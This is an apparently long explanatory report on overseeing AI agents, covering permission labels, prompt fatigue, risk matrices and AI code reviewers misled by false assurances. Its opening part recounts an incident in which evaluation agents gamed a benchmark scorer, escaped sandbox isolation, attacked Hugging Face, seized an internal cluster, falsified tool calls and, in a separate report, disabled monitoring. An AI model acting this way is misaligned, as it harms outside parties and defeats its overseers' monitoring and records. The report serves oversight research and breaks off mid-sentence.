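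Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the shared service to communicate, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

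Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. They believed the scorer would check whether they had obtained the data by the intended method, but OpenAI's version did not check this.

The agents ran in separate sandboxes but shared a service, and the assumption that they would stay separate failed. METR's understanding is that the service was not explicitly designed to keep its users from communicating, and the ordinary permission to install packages was enough to leave a message. The isolation between agents was therefore declared but not enforced. OpenAI did enforce the barrier to the internet, but the shared service had its own internet connection for downloading packages, and the agents exploited vulnerabilities in the service to use it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and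 the road ahead* (2026) says that the company had tested the sandbox beforehand and that the vulnerabilities were previously unknown.

Because this was a test of what its models could do, OpenAI ran them with fewer restrictions than its public products have. This was reasonable, because it is hard to measure the skill of a model that keeps refusing tasks. But OpenAI also left out its monitoring of the models' written reasoning, which it already used on many training runs and on most internal coding work. It later found that with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, the models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same evaluation.

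The agents affected systems outside the test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, although OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

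OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible and paused part of its training programme. It now requires monitoring of the reasoning of any model that uses tools in training or evaluation and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved.

OpenAI set the dates that METR's investigation covered and could redact non-public information, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except what the text notes. There were so many long transcripts that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable, so the counts are best treated as estimates. OpenAI's own account matches METR's on the shared service and the attack.

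### Law and outside assessment of developers' internal use

The model mainly responsible for the attack was for internal research only, and developers generally have fewer legal duties for models they keep in-house. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the most heavily trained models to publish a transparency report before they deploy a new one. The law defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, so a company that uses a model only internally doesn't have to publish the report.

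The law does cover internal use, however. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

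A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception can also count if a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring and this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception. Whether the July attack qualifies is debatable, because METR found that the agents that tampered with their records were trying to fool an automated scorer, and ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception.

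A recital to the European Union's AI Act says that the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act's voluntary code of practice calls for developers to manage severe risks throughout a model's life, including before release. A research model that a company never intends to release may fall outside both the duties and the code.

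In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack under broader laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested that claim yet. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

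Outside assessors might be able to see how a developer uses its own models when the public can't, but METR's July investigation shows how much they depend on the developer. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, METR read more than a thousand transcripts but could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack.

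Both leading American developers have since announced more lasting arrangements. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, each with an agreed scope. The organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Both arrangements are voluntary, so they don't help when a developer doesn't want assessors.

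### Why internal use might still deserve less scrutiny

A firm has sensible reasons to treat internal use as lower risk. It knows who its users are and can discipline anyone who misuses an agent. It can also keep fuller records of its staff's work than of its customers' conversations, and it can switch off an internal tool without cutting off paying customers.

Parts of the July incident support this. OpenAI was able to give METR about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and it quarantined the model without interrupting any product. It later ran its current monitoring on records of the incident and concluded that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

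But that monitoring wasn't running on the evaluation, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. One of OpenAI's teams noticed the agents' messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. In early July the shared service broke down under the agents' activity. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and the evaluations resumed. The leaders of that response didn't know how significant the messages were, and by 8 July the agents were communicating again.

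OpenAI was also slow to shut down the evaluation. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, six days before an alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin the shutdown. OpenAI could have ended the attack at any time, but didn't know it was happening.

Agents can also interfere with the records. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some falsified tool calls, all small in scale. According to Boone, California's complaint cites an October report by OpenAI that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A system with few human users can still have many agents, since a single set of experiments launched tens of thousands.

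Internal use makes good oversight easier, but a firm still has to set that oversight up. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the relevant activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. A reviewer can reasonably give credit for an arrangement like that. For the staff assistant, the reviewer would need to find out whether anyone reads the log of addresses that `fetch_page` requests, and who can revoke the mail token on a weekend.

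## How people respond to permission labels and prompts

There is plenty of evidence that people pay poor attention to permissions. It is harder to show that labels lower their scrutiny, because two other things produce the same result. Frequent prompts tire people, who then approve requests without reading them. Systems also use permission categories to decide when to ask for approval, so people see no prompt for some actions.

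Suppose the staff assistant searches mail it had no reason to open, and the employee doesn't object. The employee may have been reassured by the "read-only" label, or may have seen so many prompts that day that they were approving them without reading. Or the client may have approved the search automatically because of its label. A better label would help only if the employee had read the original one and been reassured by it.

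### Attention to Android's permission screen

Much of the research is on phone permissions. Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions just before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. Each permission appeared in small type under a large category heading, such as "Phone calls".

Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 people in the observed group who had installed an app before, 4 (17%) looked at the permissions, 10 knew that the screen listed them but didn't look, and 10 had never noticed the list.

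Few people understood the permissions either. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly, and the average score was 21%. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones.

The category headings misled people by making permissions seem broader than they were, the opposite of categorical reassurance. In the laboratory, 29% of participants' descriptions of a permission were too broad, and almost all of these errors came from the heading. One participant thought that an app with permission to read contacts, listed under "Personal Information", could also see passwords. Felt and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that such exaggeration also reduces attention, because people have little reason to read individual warnings if every app seems dangerous.

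People did better with the word "read". Only 10 of 54 respondents thought that permission to read text messages also let an app send them. But they were bad at working out what an app could not do. Only 9 of 25 people answered correctly when asked whether a particular app on their own phone could send texts without their knowledge. To rule out an ability, a user has to know which permission would grant it and notice that this permission is missing from the list.

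The study also found signs of fatigue. About 90% of apps showed permission warnings, and three of the ten people who knew about the permission list but ignored it said they used to read it. This suggests that repetition contributed to their inattention, but three remarks can't establish how much. No one in the study saw the same permissions without category headings, so the study can't show how the headings themselves affected attention.

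### Permissions that arrive without a prompt

Android 6, released in 2015, replaced the installation screen with prompts that appear when an app first needs a permission. To limit the number of prompts, Google put related permissions into groups. Once a user grants one permission in a group, a later version of the app can add any other from that group, and Android grants it without asking the user. An app allowed to receive text messages can therefore gain the ability to send them.

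In *Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps*, Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2020) compared each of 2,865,553 app releases with the app's previous release. They looked for "dangerous" permissions, Android's term for those that normally need the user's consent. In ApkPure, an app store, about 17% of apps had at some point requested a dangerous permission that Android would grant without asking the user. In AndroZoo, a much larger research archive, the figure was about 7%. The apps' code used at least 56% of these permissions.

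The 17% figure overstates the problem. Of the 2,135 ApkPure apps it covers, 1,322 had asked to read storage they could already write to, which gave them no new access. Calciati and colleagues excluded these requests from their charts but apparently not from the 17% figure.

Some of the remaining cases were serious. One version of a children's quiz game requested access to the list of accounts on the phone. A version published two days later requested access to the user's contacts, which are in the same permission group, and sent the entire contact list to a server as soon as the game started. The researchers inspected only a few dozen of the most suspicious apps by hand, so they can't say how common this is.

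Android still lets an updated app gain a new permission without asking the user, if the user has already approved another permission in the same group. In May 2026, Akanji, Egele and Stringhini reported in *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* that they had tested all nine groups of dangerous permissions on Android 16 phones. Each time, an updated app gained a new permission with no prompt or notification. They also compared versions of 2,244,575 apps and found that 381,026 of them (17%) had gained permissions within a group the user would already have approved.

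That total covers more than a decade, and the practice has become much rarer. About 22,000 apps gained permissions in this way in 2016, compared with roughly 500 to 2,700 a year from 2022 to 2024. For 23% of the apps that gained permissions, the two versions came from different app stores, so users may never have received some of these updates.

Telling users about these changes need not overwhelm them. Akanji and colleagues built a notifier and ran it for 96 days on one phone with 214 apps. It detected 23 silent additions, about one every four days.

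Android treats a user's consent to a category of permissions as consent to everything in it, so it doesn't show further prompts. This isn't evidence that users are inattentive, since they can't overlook a prompt that never appears. An MCP client that automatically approves every tool marked read-only handles consent in much the same way.

### What people decide when the phone keeps asking

Silent approval would matter less if people would have agreed anyway. Mendes, Brandão and colleagues tested whether they would in *Effect of User Expectation on Mobile App Privacy*. They lent 93 volunteers in Portugal modified phones, with each volunteer's own apps installed, for at least a week. The phones showed a prompt to allow or deny access whenever an app checked for a permission, unless the volunteer had answered the same prompt in the previous 30 minutes. Each prompt also included a question about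 whether the volunteer expected the request, given what they were doing.

Apps made an average of 837 requests per person per day, so asking people every time would be impossible in practice. The volunteers answered 65,261 requests, about 3% of the total, and had not expected 46% of them. They allowed 92% of the requests they expected but only 38% of the others.

In 15% of their decisions, the volunteers refused a request that standard Android 9 would have granted automatically because they had already allowed that app the same permission. Their earlier approval therefore didn't reliably predict what they wanted later. Some refusals may have come from irritation at being asked again, and the question about expectations may have made people think harder than usual. The volunteers were mostly students, and 57% had a background in computing. The study kept Android's permission groups, so it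 doesn't show how often people would refuse a new permission *within* a group.

### Approval rates and fatigue among agent users

Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) put the approval rate at 93%. By August, it was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* treats the 93% figure as a sign that human oversight isn't working. But an approval rate alone can't show this. If 97 out of 100 commands are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve 97 of them. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, so they don't approve everything by reflex. (Someone may reject a plan because it is a poor one, though, not because it is dangerous.)

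Anthropic also ran an experiment, which is better evidence. It paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the timing of the dangerous prompt, so testers who clicked quickly may be overrepresented among those who had already seen 50 prompts. Fatigue can't explain why about 83% approved the command early on. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at stake, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was explaining why an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, should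 replace manual approval by default.

Other researchers still treat the effect of repetition as an open question. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (November 2026), an exploratory study of developers, proposes a hypothesis for future work that developers review requests less closely as they receive more of them in a session.

Many users turn the prompts off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some had apparently switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. By August, 62% of users had at some point bypassed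 the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Users who tire of prompts can switch on automatic approval, and then they are no longer asked. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do, and a few cases involved both problems. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains, so even an alert user might approve something harmful. All the reports involve damage, so they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval causes harm.

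Because Claude Code doesn't ask before reading files, its approval rates also reveal little about how people treat read-only access.

### Whether "read-only" itself reassures

The closest evidence is in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 98.1% said they were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 82.2% said they were more willing to grant permissions in a controlled or isolated environment. About three-quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. One interviewee said, "When it's trying to write, I pay much more, much closer attention". Three other interviewees said they paid less attention when the agent was in a controlled environment.

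These answers, from people who use agents at work, fit the claim that labels lower scrutiny. But people who are willing to grant access may still have examined the request, and preferring read access to write access is often sensible. The survey also relied on self-reports, which can be flattering. In the Android research, 57% of survey respondents claimed to have rejected an app because of its permissions, but only 20% of the laboratory participants could give details of a time they had done so. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful over time, so fatigue is present in this group too.

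In the same survey, nearly everyone favoured read-only access, but 58.9% said they would *never* give an agent access to email or other personal information. The staff assistant's `search_mail` is read-only access to email. The same person might approve it on a form that says "read-only" and refuse it on one that says "reads your email", though Salerno and colleagues didn't test this.

The experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) described actions by their consequences. Yan recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. A second group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or accessing private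 information, and then decided only the cases that their rules sent back to them. For a third group, a model screened the actions first.

The table gives the share of prompts that people approved for four of the unrequested actions.

| Unrequested action | Group deciding every action | Group setting category rules first |
|---|---|---|
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 73.9% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 65.2% |
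| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 58.6% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 48.4% |

People who decided whether to allow each action approved reading private messages exactly as often as deleting a file. The group had only 34 members, so the exact match is partly luck, but there is no sign that they considered reading harmless when the prompt described what the agent would read.

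The group with category rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, so fatigue should have affected it less. Yet it approved a larger percentage of the unrequested actions it was prompted about. Part of the gap arises because that percentage leaves out people whose rules refused the action automatically. For example, anyone who had chosen "never" for private information didn't see a prompt about private messages. But even when Yan counted automatic refusals, the group blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on every action.

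Setting the rules may have made people feel protected, but Yan didn't test that explanation. The groups also differed in several ways, and Yan added participants to the category group after the initial random assignment. The experiment gives reason to doubt that sorting permissions into categories automatically makes people safer, but it doesn't show that feeling protected was the cause.

### Oversharing without a reassuring label

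People also grant too much access when no permission label encourages them to. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues recruited 205 people online to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each person made 20 decisions about sharing data with the assistant's tools. Five of the requests included data that the task didn't need, and every request carried a warning that it might include such data.

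Only 3% of participants never shared unnecessary data. When participants believed that an unnecessary item was needed, they shared it 78.2% of the time, and even when they correctly believed it wasn't needed, they shared it about 38% of the time. They made only twenty decisions, too few to cause much fatigue, and the system asked them about each one. The most likely explanation is that people often can't tell what a task requires and give the agent the benefit of the doubt.

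Broad categories were also a poor guide to what people wanted. Within travel, participants would let the assistant always share data with a weather tool in 50.8% of cases, but with cloud storage in only 17.8%. The cloud storage requests involved documents such as passport scans. As in the other agent studies, people responded to what the agent would see.

Wu and colleagues propose a system that learns a user's preferences and answers permission requests automatically. It matched participants' choices 85.1% of the time, or 94.4% when it decided only the cases in which its confidence was highest. These figures measure agreement with the user, so a system that copied someone who overshares would score well. Such a system would reduce prompt fatigue, but users would see fewer of the decisions made for them.

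### From users to professional reviewers

Most people in these studies were users, who want to finish a task that the prompt interrupts. A security reviewer is paid to look for problems, usually fills in a form instead of facing repeated interruptions, and may know that "read-only" doesn't rule out disclosure. But reviewers with long queues also face repetition, and the data at risk usually isn't their own.

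Even trained professionals may not respond to a label the way they expect. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as written by a language model, but didn't review it more thoroughly overall. That label was a warning, so the study doesn't show how reviewers respond to a reassuring one.

None of these studies involved a reviewer reading a permission label on a form, though the experiments on judged risk come closer. A firm could test this directly by giving half its reviewers the staff assistant's form with "read-only" and "internal" ticked, and the other half a form with the description "reads employees' mail and opens any web page". It could then count how many in each group ask whether the agent can send the mail's contents to a website.

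## How categories change judgments of risk

Psychologists have proposed a reason why a permission label might reassure even a careful reader. People tend to treat the members of a category as alike and its boundary as a barrier. A reviewer who thinks this way would see a read-only search of employees' mail as about as risky as a read-only search of the canteen menu, and both as safer than any tool that can write. Most of the evidence comes from experiments outside computing, on earthquakes, floods and cars that won't start.

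### State borders as barriers

According to Scientific American's *Border Bias and Our Perception of Risk*, people think of Olympia as close to Spokane because both cities are in Washington, although Olympia is much closer to Portland, across the border in Oregon. In *Border Bias* (2010), Arul Mishra and Himanshu Mishra of the University of Utah tested whether the same habit affects judgments of danger.

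In one study, volunteers from 32 US states imagined building a holiday home at a mountain resort in either Washington or Oregon. They then received a map and news of an earthquake, which had struck a town in Washington in one version and a town in Oregon in the other. The earthquake was 200 miles from each resort in both versions, but people judged the home in the same state as the earthquake to be significantly riskier.

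In a second study, Mishra and Mishra told residents of Salt Lake City, Utah, about a radioactive waste site under construction 165 miles away. They told some people that the site was in Utah and others that it was in neighbouring Nevada. They also varied the map, showing the state border as either a thick dark line or a light dotted one. When the site was in Nevada, people who saw the dotted line judged the risk of contamination to be much greater than those who saw the thick one. A difference between the two states' safety rules might explain why someone would worry less about a site in Nevada, but it can't explain why the look of the border on the map affected people's judgments.

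Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, applies the idea to computer networks in *Border Bias and Risk Perception in Information Security*. A firewall may make people underestimate the risk of intrusion even if its settings let most traffic through, and Zeltser wonders whether people would trust it more if it were drawn with a heavier icon. The analogy is not based on an experiment, and it is imperfect because a state border does nothing to stop an earthquake, whereas a firewall usually blocks something. People who feel safer behind a firewall are therefore partly right.

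### Doubts about border bias

The effect may depend on how researchers measure it. Suppose everyone thinks the home across the border is safer by one point on a 100-point scale. If they had to choose between the two homes, they would all choose that one, and the bias would look large even though their ratings would differ by only one point.

Bourget, Carlson and colleagues (2017), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, predicted that border bias would disappear if researchers analysed it on a continuous scale, and reported that their results supported this. The conference poster's abstract gives no numbers, so the work is a reason to doubt border bias but does not refute it. The objection may not apply to the waste-site study, which compared how much risk people perceived rather than which home they chose.

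An earlier student replication, Gardiner's *Closer Than You Think* (2015), gave mixed support. In a pilot, people chose between homes in Massachusetts and New Hampshire that were equally far from a gas-drilling site that might contaminate groundwater. With no drilling site on the map, 58% chose the Massachusetts home, but only 38% did when the site was in Massachusetts. When the site was in New Hampshire, the share choosing the New Hampshire home fell only from 59% to 52%, which could easily be chance.

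Gardiner reported border bias on all three maps in the main study, of about 110 students, but the study also used forced choices and had no control map without a hazard, so the students may have preferred some homes for other reasons. On one map, both homes were in the same state, and Gardiner counted an unpredicted preference for the home nearer the border as support for border bias. No one appears to have fully replicated the study since.

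The dispute over measurement matters less to reviewers than to psychologists, because reviewers often face a forced choice too. A label that makes a risk look very slightly smaller won't change a clear decision, but it could determine which of two similar requests a busy reviewer reads closely.

### How a risk matrix can rank risks wrongly

Organisations often sort risks with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) explain in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* that the users include governments, armed forces, standards bodies and people who assess risks only occasionally in their jobs. The UK's National Risk Register has five likelihood bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%, and five impact bands.

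Colours usually group the cells of a risk matrix into broader bands. In workplace safety, green generally means a risk is acceptable, yellow means it needs more work to reduce it, and red means it is unacceptable. According to *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, organisations often state these meanings as clear-cut rules, but the preferred practice is to treat them as indicators that help people decide.

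In 2008, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a risk matrix can give a smaller risk a higher rating than a larger one. The usual measure of a risk's size is its expected loss, the chance of the event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose a firm's matrix counts a chance below 50% a year as low and damage below $500,000 as low, and anything else as high. A risk that is low on both gets a low rating, and one that is high on only one gets a medium rating. The figures below are invented.

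| Risk | Chance in a year | Damage | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent leaks customer data | 40% | $350,000 | $140,000 | Low |
| An agent corrupts records | 65% | $100,000 | $65,000 | Medium |
| An agent makes a fraudulent payment | 10% | $650,000 | $65,000 | Medium |

The leak has the lowest rating even though its expected loss is more than twice that of either other risk. It falls just inside the low band on both axes, and the matrix does not record how close it is to the edge.

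These three risks follow a pattern in which the more damaging ones are less likely. If *p* is the chance and *d* is the damage in millions of dollars, each satisfies

*p* + *d* = 0.75.

On this line, every risk rated low has an expected loss *p* × *d* of more than $125,000, and every risk rated medium has an expected loss of $125,000 or less. The matrix therefore ranks every pair of low and medium risks in the wrong order, whereas tossing a coin would rank half of them correctly. The blog Eight to Late (2009) reports that Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, and adds that the pattern is common because many organisations face a mixture of frequent small losses and rare large ones.

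This criticism has limits. Sutherland and colleagues point out that most of the theoretical objections concern matrices with numerical scales, while many organisations use rougher grades. A firm may also have good reason to worry more about a rare disaster than its expected loss suggests. But using words instead of numbers doesn't prevent ranking errors, and it makes them harder to notice.

Cox suggested that, at a minimum, every risk in a matrix's red band should be larger than every risk in its green band. A matrix can meet this standard only if a yellow band separates the two, so that no red cell shares an edge with a green one. Otherwise, two risks on either side of a shared edge could have almost the same likelihood but very different severity, and the larger could be on the green side.

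A permission label such as "read-only" either applies or does not, so it has no level for moderate risk. It also classifies agents by their kind of access, which is only loosely related to how likely or severe any harm would be. An agent that can read but not edit the payroll is a bigger risk than one that can edit the canteen menu, yet the payroll agent is the one labeled "read-only."

### Whether bands and colours change decisions

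A badly designed matrix does little harm if people can still judge the risks correctly. Sutherland and colleagues tested how well people understand matrices in two online experiments with 2,699 participants in total. The 1,426 people in the first experiment matched the UK population by age and sex. Each read about flood risks in one of three matrix designs or in a short paragraph of text, then answered questions that involved comparing risks.

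The matrices were not always better than the text. Numbering the bands 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 helped, because each likelihood band was about five times the one before. People who see the numbers 1 to 5 may assume that the steps are equal. A form that offers "low", "medium" and "high" gives them even less information about the size of the steps.

Proto, Recchia and colleagues at Cambridge's Winton Centre, which studied how to communicate risk, tested the effect of colour in risk matrices in two randomised studies published in 2023. Participants chose between ways of reducing a risk or said how much they would pay for a reduction. They tended to value a reduction more if it moved the risk into a cell of a different colour. The evidence was preliminary, but the objection about border bias applies less to it because it included amounts of money as well as forced choices. The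 effect was strongest among highly numerate people, who are the most likely to use risk matrices at work. The researchers recommend leaving colour out when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them.

If permission labels work the same way, they could distort what a project team fixes as well as what a reviewer examines. Suppose the staff assistant also had a tool for saving draft emails. Removing that tool would make the agent read-only. Limiting `search_mail` to the past month would not change the label, but it might reduce the damage from a leak more. A team that wants a quick approval has a reason to remove the drafting tool and leave the mail search unrestricted.

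### What happens when someone lists the ways to fail

A label can also reassure people by leaving things out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied this in 1978 with fault trees, diagrams that break a failure into its possible causes. Their tree of reasons a car might fail to start had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and vandalism, plus a final branch for all other problems. Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

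People who saw the full tree assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had assigned 39% of failures to those three causes, so the second group should have assigned about 47% to "all other problems". They assigned only 14%.

Experts made this mistake too. Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience assigned 22% of failures to a catch-all category, but 44% to the same causes when the fault tree listed them separately. They already knew about these causes, such as ignition faults. A security reviewer may likewise know that a web request can carry data out of the firm, but still give that risk little weight on a form that lists only writing, deleting and sending.

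Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results in 1994 with support theory. It holds that people judge the probability of a *description* of an event, not of the event itself. Each description has a level of support, *s*, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true and not B is

P(A, B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

If A covers two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then naming them can increase the support:

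*s*(A) ≤ *s*(A₁ or A₂) ≤ *s*(A₁) + *s*(A₂).

For example, suppose a reviewer's support is 2 for "the agent leaks data" and 8 for "it does not". The reviewer judges the probability of a leak to be 2/10, or 20%. The reviewer then considers two separate routes, a leak through a web address and a leak through an image in a message, and each has a support of 1.5. If the support for "it does not" stays at 8, the judged probability of a leak rises to 3/11, or about 27%, even though the agent has not changed.

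Estimating each part of a category separately can make the total more or less accurate. Tversky and Koehler asked students about causes of death in the United States. The students estimated that natural causes accounted for 58% of deaths, but the estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of over 90%. For unnatural causes, the single estimate of 32% was already too high, and the separate estimates added up to 53%, even further from the true figure of under 10%.

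A long list of attacks could therefore make a harmless agent look dangerous. But Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that naming unusual examples of a category could lower its judged probability, presumably because people concentrated on the weak examples. So a reviewer who reads a list of far-fetched attacks might conclude that the agent is safe. Listing failure paths is useful because someone can check whether each path works, but the list's length is not itself evidence.

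Broad categories do not always reassure people, and Android's permission headings made them more worried. But "read-only" may still reassure, because the label shows which dangers are excluded and not which remain.

### AI models that review code

AI models increasingly help review software. They are easier to experiment on than professional reviewers because a researcher can show a model the same code many times and change only one sentence of the prompt.

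In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 435 vulnerable pieces of code and a harmless counterpart of each. In some prompts they stated that an automated security analysis had marked the code "SAFE", and in others that it had marked it "VULNERABLE". In a milder version, they stated only whether the code had passed its security checks. For each model, the table shows the percentage of vulnerabilities found after the alarming statement minus the percentage found after the reassuring one. A negative number means that the model found more after the reassuring statement.

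| Model | Marked safe or vulnerable | Passed or failed checks |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | 40.9 | 20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.1 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 27.7 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 25.4 | 16.6 |
| LLaMA 4 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.3 | 7.8 |
| GPT 5.2 | −9.3 | −0.5 (not significant) |
| Mistral 3 | −9.4 | 21.6 |

Most of the models found fewer vulnerabilities when told that code was safe, but GPT 5.2 seems to have become more careful, and Mistral 3 found more or fewer depending on the wording. These models are no longer the latest, and the prompt limited their explanations to ten words, which may have restricted their reasoning. A firm can't assume that its own AI reviewer would react as any of them did.

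For nearly every model, false alarms on the harmless code rose or fell with detections, often by a similar amount. The statements mostly changed how often a model flagged code, not how well it could tell vulnerable code from safe code.

The table compares reassurance with alarm, so it doesn't show which of the two had the effect. Another part of the study compared each with a neutral prompt. One prompt said that correctly identifying safe code keeps development running smoothly and prevents delays, and it reduced the share of vulnerabilities found by an average of 25 percentage points. A warning about the damage a missed vulnerability could cause made almost no difference. A human reviewer under pressure to clear a queue gets much the same message as in the first prompt, although nobody has shown that people respond to it as strongly.

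In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) examined claims that a model could check for itself. They wrote a program that produces notes about risky operations in code, and falsified some of them to create false assurances and false alarms. A false assurance could say that line 12 checks a value before the code uses it when line 12 does not, and a false alarm could say that a check is missing when it is there. Liu and Gao compared each kind of false note with true notes about the same operations.

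The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerabilities when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. But false alarms raised the share of repaired code it correctly judged safe from 67% to 79%. The alarms led the model to look for the supposedly missing check, which it found, whereas the assurances gave it no reason to look.

Liu and Gao measure this difference as an asymmetry, *A*:

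*A* = (rise in "safe" verdicts after false assurances) − (rise in "vulnerable" verdicts after false alarms).

Relative to the true notes, deepseek-chat's "safe" verdicts on vulnerable code rose by 0.11 and its "vulnerable" verdicts on repaired code fell by 0.12. *A* is the first change minus the second, so *A* = 0.11 − (−0.12) = 0.23. *A* would be zero if a model followed both kinds of false note equally. Liu and Gao then recorded a prediction and ran seven further models, which had an average *A* of 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). False assurances lowered detection by 13 to 19 points in four of the seven.

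Some models were not misled. Two of the first four that Liu and Gao tested found 87% to 90% of the vulnerabilities whichever notes they saw, though they also flagged most of the repaired code. Liu and Gao also cite a 100-sample benchmark in which Thornton found that misleading code comments had no significant effect on leading models.

Telling a model to treat the notes as claims to verify seemed to help at first, but the improvement didn't replicate on new code. Having the model check each note in a separate step and then showing it which notes had failed worked better. On 300 new pairs of code samples, this raised deepseek-chat's detection by 12 points when it was given false assurances. A second model gained about half as much, which was not statistically significant.

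Both studies concern individual pieces of code, not deployments, and the assurances that misled the models were false. The studies therefore apply most directly to a tool whose supplier wrongly declares it read-only. The staff assistant's labels are correct, but they don't cover what makes it dangerous. An AI reviewer that checked whether `search_mail` can write would confirm the label and might check nothing else.

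### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether permission labels change how professional reviewers assess an agent deployment. The findings on borders, coloured cells and fault trees make it reasonable to expect some effect on security reviewers, but its size is unknown, and their training may remove it.

Comparing a form that has labels with one that has a plain description, as a firm could easily do, would leave one thing unclear. If the groups differed, the labels might have reassured one group or the description might have alarmed the other. Separating these effects takes four versions of the form, all with the same technical details attached:

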